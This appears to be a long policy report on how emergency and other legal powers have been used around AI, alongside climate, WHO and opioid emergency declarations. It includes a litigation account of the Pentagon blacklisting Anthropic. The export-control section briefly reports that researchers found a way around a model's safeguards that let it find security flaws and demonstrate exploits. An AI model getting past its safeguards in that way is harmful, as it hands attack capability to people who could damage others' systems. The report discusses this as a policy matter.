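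The main federal requirement to report on frontier AI training lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it by executive order. The investment limits survived the change of president, probably because both parties wanted to restrain China, and Congress has since made them harder to undo.

### The energy emergency

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14156, which declared a national energy emergency under the NEA. He found that the country's energy supply was inadequate and unreliable, and that American technological leadership depended on improving it. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined him to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help get it built.

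The order told agencies to use whatever emergency powers they had to speed up energy projects. In April 2025 the Interior Department cut some environmental reviews, which can take years, to about 14 days for simpler projects and 28 days for the most complex. Another executive order that month named AI data centres as a cause of the surge in electricity demand. In May, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The department has renewed that order repeatedly.

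Both departments depended on the declaration less than it might appear. The Interior Department relied on existing rules for emergencies in environmental reviews. The Energy Department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets officials decide for themselves that an electricity emergency exists. The declaration gave both departments a presidential finding to cite and a clear instruction to hurry.

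The benefit to data centres is hard to measure because a coal plant that stays open supplies everyone on the regional grid. A faster permit for a mine does not help a data centre that is waiting for turbines. Trump's order also left wind and solar out of its definition of energy, although solar farms are among the quickest power sources to build, which suggests that powering AI was not its only aim.

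In February 2025, Senate Democrats used the NEA's fast procedure to force a vote on ending the emergency. They lost 52 to 47.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used powers meant for hostile suppliers against Anthropic, an American AI company. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

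On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider. The Pentagon sent formal notice on 4 March, putting a $200 million contract at risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described the power it used as "normally reserved for foreign adversaries".

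Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that don't require a declared emergency: section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act lets an excluded company go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring challenges in two courts, and it got opposite results.

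On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban on Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could keep working for other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. These restrictions were already much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had announced.

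The final rulings also conflict. In August the California court held that the section 3252 designation violated the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act, two to one. It found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and Hegseth's actions, and treated the designation as a response to failed contract talks.

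Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also excused the Pentagon's hurried procedure because of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The government had not declared an emergency, but it got much of the latitude that people expect from one.

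The Pentagon's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its own model and most can update it later. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require large developers to keep the ability to cut off users and shut a model down, and the Pentagon could treat that control as a reason to exclude them.

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling make a rehearing more likely than usual.

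### Two models taken offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department came closer than any other agency to shutting down a frontier model when it placed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

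The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic brought the models back.

Commerce normally imposes such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law that needs no declared emergency. (Before that law, export controls ran for years on an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared in 2001 because Congress had let the previous statute expire. Trump was still renewing that emergency in 2025, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) shows.)

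The episode shows that the government can already get a dangerous model switched off quickly, before it causes a disaster. But the shutdown was total only because Anthropic's sign-up system didn't check customers' nationality. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including American hackers. Export controls also don't stop a developer from training the next model. They are a poor substitute for a law that limits what a model may do, whoever is using it.

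### Which powers slowed AI and which sped it up

| Action | Legal basis | Did it need a declared emergency? | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI, from 2023 | IEEPA, later the COINS Act | Yes, until Congress legislated | Meant to slow China's AI; size of effect unknown |
| Reports on large training runs, 2023 to 2025 | DPA | No | Little direct effect on speed; gave officials information |
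| Faster energy permits and power plant orders, from 2025 | NEA declaration, plus environmental rules and the Federal Power Act | The president declared one, but the main tools have their own tests | Meant to speed up American AI, among other aims |
| Supply-chain designations of Anthropic, 2026 | Two procurement laws | No | Removed Claude from Pentagon work; did not stop development |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export control law | No | Took two American models offline for part of a month |

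Both presidents who declared an emergency were trying to keep the United States ahead or to give its industry more electricity. The only action that held back an American model, even briefly, was taken under a standing export law. Campaigners who expect a declaration to slow AI therefore have no example to cite, though five cases from two administrations are too few to rule out a future president using an emergency to restrain American developers.

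Two existing national emergencies cover some of the dangers people associate with AI. President Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and Trump renewed it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Trump declared the other in 2019 over foreign technology in American networks and renewed it in May, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information* (2026). If foreign hackers use AI to attack an American hospital, the president can already impose sanctions on them under the 2015 emergency, so a new AI emergency under IEEPA would add little.

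### The outages of November 2026

In November the White House chose not to call an alarming week of outages a crisis. On Thursday 12 November a Microsoft failure disrupted email for many companies. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest stop to American air travel since 11 September 2001. On Monday a United Airlines failure delayed about 150 flights, and a JPMorgan Chase fault disrupted some banking. On Tuesday the National Security Agency reported a "temporary degradation" of its network, and Apple and Marriott also had outages.

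White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis said there was "no crisis" for Americans to worry about, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*. Vice-President J.D. Vance said that friends had been asking him whether to build a bunker and that he told them no.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and coordinated action by another state, the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports. He blamed the NSA's outage on patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The flaw, which someone had found with AI in October, could have let hackers control servers remotely. Clayton said many organisations were upgrading their systems at once, and some systems were "not coming back as expected", according to the Cyprus Mail.

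The other organizations gave separate explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The FAA pointed to a newly installed router and a data overload. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the agency's new AI tool had played no part, but four days after the flights stopped he admitted that the root cause was still unclear.

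Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the incidents were completely unrelated, but Clayton's talk of everyone patching at once implies that at least some had a common cause. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, took a view close to Clayton's, saying that AI was exposing flaws faster than companies and agencies could safely fix them. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had told members of Congress much the same in private, but Reuters could not verify the story.

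Beyond that, people were guessing. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, "such as AI". Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but could not rule it out. Marlin's argument depends on how often such failures happen in a normal week, and he gave no figure. Faults like JPMorgan's occur periodically, and United had an equally disruptive failure in 2025 that attracted less notice. After the flights stopped, reporters and the public were looking for other problems. Some people suspected staff cuts at the FAA, United and Microsoft, but there is no evidence that those caused the outages either.

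The disruptions to air travel, banking and a classified network that Sanders cited in his speech two weeks later did happen, but they do not support his main fear. Officials have tied only the NSA outage directly to AI, and in that case people used AI to find a flaw and then had trouble installing the fix. No official has said that an AI system acted against its operators in any of the outages. The week's events are better evidence that AI can strain old computer systems even when people use it to protect them.

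A declaration would not have done much about that strain. Organisations needed time to test their patches, but Google warned the same week that hackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack on anyone who hadn't installed it. The president could have used the DPA to put urgent repairs ahead of other work without declaring an emergency. The FAA also needed money to modernise, and Bis said Trump was asking Congress to pass a law to provide it.

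## What climate emergency declarations achieved

Politicians have so far declared an AI emergency only in speeches, but more than 2,300 governments have formally declared a climate emergency. Almost none gained legal power by doing so, so their record is the best evidence of what a symbolic declaration can do. Many set target dates and ordered plans, far fewer found new funding, and nobody has convincingly shown that the declarations reduced emissions.

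### From a Melbourne suburb to the House of Commons

The campaign website Climate Emergency Declaration counts 2,366 jurisdictions that have declared a climate emergency. They are in 40 countries and have more than a billion inhabitants. The count is undated and includes both national parliaments and very small councils. Its figure of over 600 British councils, for example, must include parish and town councils, because Britain has only 408 larger local authorities. The governments also share no definition of a climate emergency, according to Quartz's *Climate emergency declarations cover 14 percent of the world population*, which gave a slightly lower total that included 18 countries and the European Union.

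Darebin, a council in suburban Melbourne, made the first climate emergency declaration on 5 December 2016. Hoboken in New Jersey and Berkeley in California followed in 2018. That October the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific advisory body, published its report on 1.5°C of warming, and school strikes and protests by the group Extinction Rebellion spread soon after. *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments’ Declarations of Climate Emergency* (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021) counted 26 local declarations by December 2018 and 919 a year later.

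On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons approved a motion from Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, declaring "an environment and climate emergency". The government didn't oppose it, so MPs held no formal vote. The motion, which had no legal force, asked ministers to aim for net zero emissions before 2050, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emitted.

Eight weeks later, ministers made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement, replacing a target of an 80 percent cut in emissions. The new target would probably have come without the motion. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, and the advisers recommended net zero by 2050 on 2 May, the day after the debate, so they must have done the work before MPs declared an emergency. The motion may still have made their advice easier to accept.

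American campaigners wanted a legal declaration, not just a motion. They asked President Biden to declare a climate emergency under the National Emergencies Act, but he never did.

### How a declaration could change anything

The most direct way a climate emergency declaration can have an effect is by setting a deadline. *Climate Emergency Declarations Accelerating Decarbonisation* (Harvey-Scholes, 2019) studied 249 British declarations and found information on 237. About two-thirds included a date for reaching zero carbon, most often 2030, and 89 percent ordered an action plan or a report on what the declaration would mean in practice. Almost all the councils that set a date were setting their first such target. These figures cover only promises, because most of the declarations were less than a year old.

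A declaration might also help officials get staff and money. In *The role of UK local government in delivering on net zero carbon*, Gudde, Oakes and colleagues examined the public records of 308 British authorities that had declared a climate emergency by November 2020. They found that 77 percent had published nothing about how they would pay for action, and only 6 percent had published details of actual funding. Mendip set aside £80,000 for a sustainability officer, Canterbury set aside more than £500,000, and the West Midlands Combined Authority committed to spending £15 billion on local energy projects.

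After a council declares a climate emergency, residents and opposition members can remind it of what it promised. Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser (2021) interviewed 16 academics, policymakers and campaigners about the declarations in London for *What next for local government climate emergency declarations*. One campaigner suspected that some boroughs had refused to declare because a declaration could "hold them to doing something about it". Councils also used their declarations to press the national government. Harvey-Scholes found that 57 percent had written to ministers, mainly to ask for more powers and money.

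Finally, governments copy each other. Between January 2019 and January 2020, 28 of London's 32 boroughs declared climate emergencies, in motions so alike that Howarth and colleagues suspected a shared template. Copying spread the pledges quickly but didn't improve them. Another campaigner, describing how councils followed their neighbours, doubted "that a lot of thought went into coming up with the timelines".

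Public pressure came before most of this. Harvey-Scholes, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) interviewed councillors, council staff and residents for *Citizen policy entrepreneurship in UK local government climate emergency declarations*, and found that residents had helped to frame the problem, build coalitions and show councillors how much support they had. The declarations were therefore partly a result of public concern, which makes it harder to credit them with any later concern.

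### What councils did next

Only seven of the 308 British authorities that declared a climate emergency said at the time that they had a published plan for reaching net zero. In April 2020 Gudde and colleagues chose 42 authorities and searched their records for later progress. Twenty-nine had a plan or expected to publish one that year. The researchers found no sign of one for the other 13, four of which had promised to decarbonise their whole area by 2030. The pandemic had just begun, so some of the delay may not have been due to a lack of commitment.

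A more basic problem was that councils control few of the emissions they promised to eliminate. Harvey-Scholes found that the buildings, vehicles and services of 114 local authorities generally produced less than 5 percent of the emissions in their areas. The London borough of Merton said that 97.5 percent of the emissions in the borough were outside its direct control. Yet 58 percent of the declarations in Gudde and colleagues' review covered the wider community. A town council that declared an AI emergency would have even less control over the danger, although it might be able to refuse planning permission for a data centre.

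Later reviews were no more encouraging. The Environmental Law Foundation, a British charity, reviewed 376 authorities, about 79 percent of which had declared a climate emergency. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*, the charity found many good local projects but wanted councils to give their climate targets much more weight in everyday decisions. It also blamed the national government for providing too little money and guidance. In Germany, Table.Media's *Five years of 'climate emergency'* (2024) reported similar shortages of staff and funding, and said that climate had become a lower priority in the cities that had declared.

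Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues looked for motives in the texts of 300 declarations from 24 countries. The most common were political positioning, the council's earlier environmental work and pressure from civil society. They concluded that the declarations were symbolic gestures that "do not translate into radically different responses" to climate change. The texts are better evidence that the declarations were symbolic than that responses didn't change, because they can show that a council planned nothing radical but not what it did afterwards.

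Campaigners give a more favourable account. The Climate Mobilization, an American group that promotes declarations, found that places that declared an emergency had brought their targets forward from 2050 to 2040, 2035 or earlier, and had set up new ways to monitor progress. These are real changes in how a council works, but they are also the ones a committed council is most likely to make without a declaration.

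### Did declaring cut emissions?

Climate Emergency Declaration repeats an estimate that British declarations and the plans that followed will have saved about 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. That is roughly six years of the country's current emissions. The estimate can be right only if councils deliver what they promised and national policy would not have achieved the same cuts anyway.

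*Where Ambition Leads To More Action*, from the environmental charity Carbon Copy, found that emissions per person fell by 9.3 percent between 2017 and 2019 in British areas aiming for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9 percent in areas aiming for 2050. The charity's co-founder, Ric Casale, acknowledged that it could not prove cause and effect.

The dates make it very unlikely that the declarations caused the faster emissions cuts in areas with early targets. British declarations peaked in July 2019, so most councils had been under a declared emergency for six months at most when the period ended, and many had declared only near its end. Writing an action plan alone typically took six months to a year. The areas with early targets must have been cutting emissions faster already, for reasons such as the closure of a local factory, a denser population or a council that had cared about the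 climate for years.

The main obstacle to measuring what declarations do is that the authorities that declared differed politically from those that did not. In Gudde and colleagues' data, all 97 Labour-led authorities and all 23 led by Liberal Democrats had declared, but only 56 percent of those led by Conservatives had. If Labour and Liberal Democrat authorities later did more about climate, their politics might explain it. Climate Emergency Declaration's *Beyond the words* summarises a study of what 39 councils in the Australian state of Victoria did after declaring between 2016 and 2022. Because the study covers only councils that declared, it cannot separate the effect of a declaration from the commitment that led to it.

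A council can act on climate change without declaring an emergency. Bromley, a Conservative borough in London, made no declaration but chose a net zero date of 2029, a year earlier than most of its neighbours. It presented this as action rather than "mere words", in Howarth and colleagues' phrase. Researchers sometimes fail to separate declaring an emergency from being ambitious. Howarth and colleagues say Harvey-Scholes found a correlation between declaring an emergency and having a more ambitious or detailed plan, but he studied only councils that had declared one, so he could not compare them with councils that had not.

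Maennig and Rohde (2025), in *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior*, used a better design. They followed electric car registrations in German districts from 2015 to 2023 and compared the change in districts that declared an emergency with the change in those that didn't. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being richer or greener throughout. It still assumes the groups would have followed the same trend if no district had declared an emergency.

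They found no significant difference. We might expect greener districts to switch to electric cars faster anyway, which would have made declarations look effective even if they weren't, so the absence of a result is fairly informative. But it concerns only one kind of purchase, which depends heavily on prices and federal subsidies. A declaration might still change other decisions, such as how a council heats its schools.

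A good test of whether declarations changed what councils did would compare councils that narrowly passed a motion with councils that narrowly rejected one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. Three Conservative London boroughs, Barnet, Bexley and Havering, rejected motions, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion. Researchers could collect close votes from several countries.

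### Declarations that governments ignored or withdrew

The best-known contradiction came in Canada, where the House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019 and Justin Trudeau's cabinet approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline the next day. The government owned the pipeline, and the expansion would nearly triple its capacity. Trudeau argued that the profits would pay for clean energy. The declaration did not require the government to reject the project.

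Local councils faced similar choices over airports. Leeds declared a climate emergency in March 2019, but the declaration did not bind it, and in February 2021 its councillors backed a new terminal at Leeds Bradford Airport that would allow more flights. The airport later dropped the plan. North Somerset, which had also declared an emergency in 2019, refused to let Bristol Airport expand. The airport appealed, and national planning inspectors overruled the council in 2022.

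Some councils weakened proposed climate commitments before adopting them. According to the Rapid Transition Alliance's *Local civic action is growing a climate revolution from below*, Liverpool's councillors deleted every reference to an emergency from one proposal, leaving a plan with no target, timetable or budget.

Others have since withdrawn their declarations. Climate Emergency Declaration describes a backlash in 2025 as right-wing populist parties gained influence in councils in Europe and Australia. In July that year Durham County Council, newly controlled by Reform UK, rescinded its climate emergency and declared a "care emergency" over children's social care instead. Both the original declaration and its reversal needed only a council vote. A declaration that a new majority can cancel so easily is a weak way to commit a government to decades of work, unless the government has since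 turned it into contracts, budgets or law.

### Hulme's warning and the replies

Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge, worries that declarations could have too much influence. In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019), he noted that governments have used emergencies to justify suspending normal politics and constitutional rights. But he worried most that an emergency reduces the aims of public policy to a few indicators, such as progress towards net zero, and that officials then neglect whatever those indicators leave out.

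He also argued that climate was taking attention and resources away from other problems. Citing the work of Hannah Hughes, a lecturer at Cardiff University, he pointed out that people concerned with global health, biodiversity or fisheries had to compete with climate or present their subject as part of it. He asked why governments should declare an emergency for the planet "but not for the poor" or for antimicrobial resistance, which many health scientists consider a greater threat than climate change.

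The London declarations partly support his fear about narrow goals. They were mainly about carbon, and only three of the 28 mention adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a warmer climate. Yet boroughs have more power over flood planning than over most local emissions, and their own residents would benefit directly from adaptation.

There is much less evidence that climate crowded out other issues. Most councils committed too little money to deprive other services of much, and climate lost priority when COVID-19 arrived. All but four of the 308 British declarations were made between December 2018 and March 2020, after which council business largely stopped. *Climate Emergency Hazard*, a reply to Hulme published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, had anticipated something like this. It argued that climate change involves too many separate decisions for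 the world to concentrate on emissions alone for long. It also accepted that the risks Hulme raised were serious, but judged them worth taking because climate change is so urgent and pervasive.

Hulme's concern about rights has hardly been tested, because many climate declarations came from local councils, which have no power to suspend rights. A national government with emergency powers could do so. As Howarth and colleagues point out, local declarations often began with protest and petitions, so they are closer to an exercise of political freedom than a restriction of it. openDemocracy's *Climate emergency* argued that anyone who declares a climate emergency should also take a position on democracy, because countries can sustain emission cuts only if they renew their democracies too.

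*The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (Patterson, Wyborn and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research from across the social sciences and found evidence that calling something an emergency can focus public attention, shake up slow political systems and involve people who had stayed out of politics. The review also found evidence that it can silence some groups and favour quick fixes over lasting change. According to Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*, the researchers call emergency language "just one tool in the kit" and recommend enough "productive friction" to keep politicians' attention without overwhelming them or the public.

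That is sensible advice but hard to follow, because nobody knows in advance how much friction is enough. In one of the review's examples, described in Newswise's *Climate emergencies do they help*, school strikes inspired by Greta Thunberg contributed to councils' decisions to declare an emergency. Years of campaigning in emergency terms had led to those declarations, so the example is good evidence of what a protest movement can achieve but much weaker evidence of what a council's vote adds.

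## What public health and national security declarations achieved

Some emergency declarations, unlike a council's climate motion, are backed by laws, budgets or contracts. The World Health Organization (WHO) has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009, and American officials have declared emergencies over opioids, the Mexican border and Iran. Their effects varied widely. President Jimmy Carter used one declaration to freeze about $12 billion of Iranian assets, while the opioid declaration gave access to a fund that held about $57,000.

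### What the World Health Organization can declare

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease and potentially need a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the final decision. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

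| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still under review in 2026, at the committee's 44th meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
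| Mpox, a second emergency | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | In force on 18 November 2026 |

A declaration gives WHO little power over governments. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, but governments can ignore them, and they lapse after three months unless he renews them. A country that restricts travel or trade more than WHO recommends must explain its reasons, but WHO can't punish it. A declaration doesn't automatically bring in money either. WHO has had a contingency fund since 2015, but it can spend from it without declaring an emergency.

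In 2024 WHO's member states added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. To qualify, an infectious disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing serious social or economic disruption. It must also require a response from the whole of government and society. The United States rejected the amendments. The new level still gives WHO no power to command governments, but it could eventually give WHO access to medical supplies. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. Countries were still negotiating the details in early 2026.

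### Influenza in 2009: declaring too readily

WHO declared its first international emergency on 25 April 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. In June it raised its pandemic alert, which used a separate scale, to the highest level. Most of the spending depended on the pandemic alert, because several European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO announced a pandemic.

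The disease was milder than officials had feared, and governments were left with far more vaccine than people wanted. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. In 2010 a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the *BMJ* reported that vaccine manufacturers had paid some of WHO's advisers. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made the suspicion harder to answer.

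In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision. It criticised the secrecy and an alert scale that measured how far a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. The critics also relied partly on a low death toll. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a later study led by American government scientists estimated roughly 150,000 to 575,000. WHO was probably right to declare an emergency in April, when nobody knew how dangerous the virus was. The waste came mainly from contracts that governments couldn't easily scale back once they knew more.

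Some governments also went well beyond WHO's advice. Egypt ordered the slaughter of about 300,000 pigs within days of the declaration, although the virus was spreading between people.

President Barack Obama declared a separate national emergency over H1N1 that October. It allowed the health secretary to waive some federal rules so that hospitals could, for example, treat flu patients at temporary sites. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) has no record of anyone ending or renewing the emergency.

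### Ebola in 2014: declaring too late

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed nearly 1,000 people. Internal emails that the Associated Press published the next year showed that some officials had hesitated because they worried that the affected countries might see a declaration as a "hostile act" and that it could hurt those countries' economies.

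An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate alert so that WHO could warn the world without going straight to its highest alert. Member states have since added a level above the existing emergency, but none below it.

Governments and aid organisations did much more after WHO declared Ebola an emergency, and the Security Council took up the outbreak in September 2014, but much of the help arrived late. In *International donations to the Ebola virus outbreak*, Karen Grépin (2015) found that donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014 but had paid out only $1.09 billion. The United States built 11 treatment centres in Liberia. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that nine had never treated an Ebola patient, because cases had fallen sharply before they opened. The outbreak killed more than 11,000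 people, and WHO ended the emergency in March 2016.

An earlier declaration might have saved thousands of lives, but the Ebola epidemic of 2026 is a reason for caution. WHO declared that emergency on 17 May, at about the time the authorities recognised the outbreak. By 17 November there were still 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

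The Ebola response has grown since May. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), a joint statement by the agencies involved, reports that laboratories have increased from two to more than two dozen and that there are close to 2,000 treatment beds. New cases have halved in Bunia, one of the larger early centres of the outbreak. But armed conflict prevents health workers from reaching some communities, about two-thirds of confirmed deaths happen outside treatment centres, and late payment of health workers has slowed the response.

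Uganda had a very different result under the same declaration. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July and praises its government for controlling the disease quickly. Uganda's outbreak was much smaller, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the declaration could not provide safe access to the people who were ill, which was what the Congolese response lacked most.

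### Did declarations bring money, speed or open borders?

With only nine cases, researchers can't isolate the effect of a declaration statistically. Most compare a few outbreaks in detail, and they have found a weak connection between how serious an outbreak is and how quickly the world responds to it.

In *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (2018), Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika. They found that slow mobilisation by governments and international bodies caused more delay than poor disease surveillance did. Responses seemed to come faster when the disease was new and when American citizens had caught it, but not when it was more severe or threatened more people. Because it covers only three outbreaks, the comparison suggests these patterns but does not establish them.

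Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined the committees' published statements in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* and found that the committees had also used their criteria inconsistently. During the Congolese Ebola epidemic that began in 2018, WHO's advisers decided three times against an emergency before supporting one in July 2019. In April 2019 they said there would be "no added benefit", which is not among the legal criteria. They may have been right about the benefit, since Congolese and international teams were already responding. A week after WHO declared the emergency, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. But the bank had another good reason to act, because Ebola had reached Goma, a city with an international airport, three days before the declaration.

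COVID-19 is the clearest case of governments failing to respond to a declaration. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) notes that the emergency WHO declared on 30 January 2020 was the highest alarm then available under international law. But many governments waited to act until March, when hospitals were filling up and WHO began using the word "pandemic", which had no legal force at the time. The independent panel on the pandemic, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, called February 2020 a lost month.

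Declarations have an especially poor record of preventing travel bans. When WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency, it explicitly recommended against general travel bans. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice, and that 43 of those refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country. We can't tell how many more countries would have closed their borders without that advice.

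Travel bans are also the main reason governments fear a declaration. If a country expects to lose trade and tourism after reporting an outbreak, it has a reason to report late. A government or company that expected a shutdown after reporting an AI incident would have the same reason not to report it.

### The opioid emergency of 2017

In the summer of 2017 a presidential commission urged Donald Trump to declare a national emergency over opioids, which killed about 47,600 Americans that year. Trump told reporters in August that the crisis was officially an emergency, but he did not sign a declaration. On 26 October the acting health secretary, Eric Hargan, declared a public health emergency under the Public Health Service Act. That law is separate from the National Emergencies Act, so opioids are not among the 91 declarations that the Brennan Center lists.

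The law gave Hargan access to a Public Health Emergency Fund, but Congress had not put significant money into it for years, and it held only $57,000. If Trump had used the Stafford Act, he could have drawn on the much larger disaster relief fund, although officials argued that this fund was meant for hurricanes and other sudden events.

The declaration also made 17 legal powers available. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had used three of them. They had surveyed doctors about an addiction medicine without the usual paperwork, approved two state Medicaid projects without the usual public notice, and sped up some research. Officials told the auditors that many of the other powers did not suit the opioid crisis because Congress had designed them for infectious diseases or natural disasters.

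Larger sums came through ordinary legislation. Congress had approved $1 billion for state opioid programmes in December 2016, ten months before the declaration. In February 2018 it agreed to spend another $6 billion over two years on opioids and mental health. Publicity from the declaration may have made the second sum easier to approve, but both parties had been calling for more money well before October.

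Annual opioid deaths rose to more than 80,000 by 2021 and stayed near that level for two years. They fell steeply in 2024, after the overdose antidote naloxone had become easier to get and the illegal drug supply had changed. Health secretaries of both parties kept renewing the opioid emergency, mostly without much notice, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in March 2025. Because the emergency was in force both while deaths were rising and when they fell, it is very unlikely to have been a major cause of either change.

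Arizona handled its own opioid emergency very differently from the federal government. Governor Doug Ducey declared it in June 2017 and ordered hospitals, police and others to report suspected overdoses within 24 hours. The state health department used those reports to draft recommendations, and the legislature passed an opioid law in January 2018. Ducey ended the emergency in May 2018 because the department had finished its list of tasks. Opioid deaths in Arizona kept rising, so the emergency was not a success against the drug itself, but it produced data and a law and then ended, which is more than the federal emergency did.

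### The border emergency of 2019

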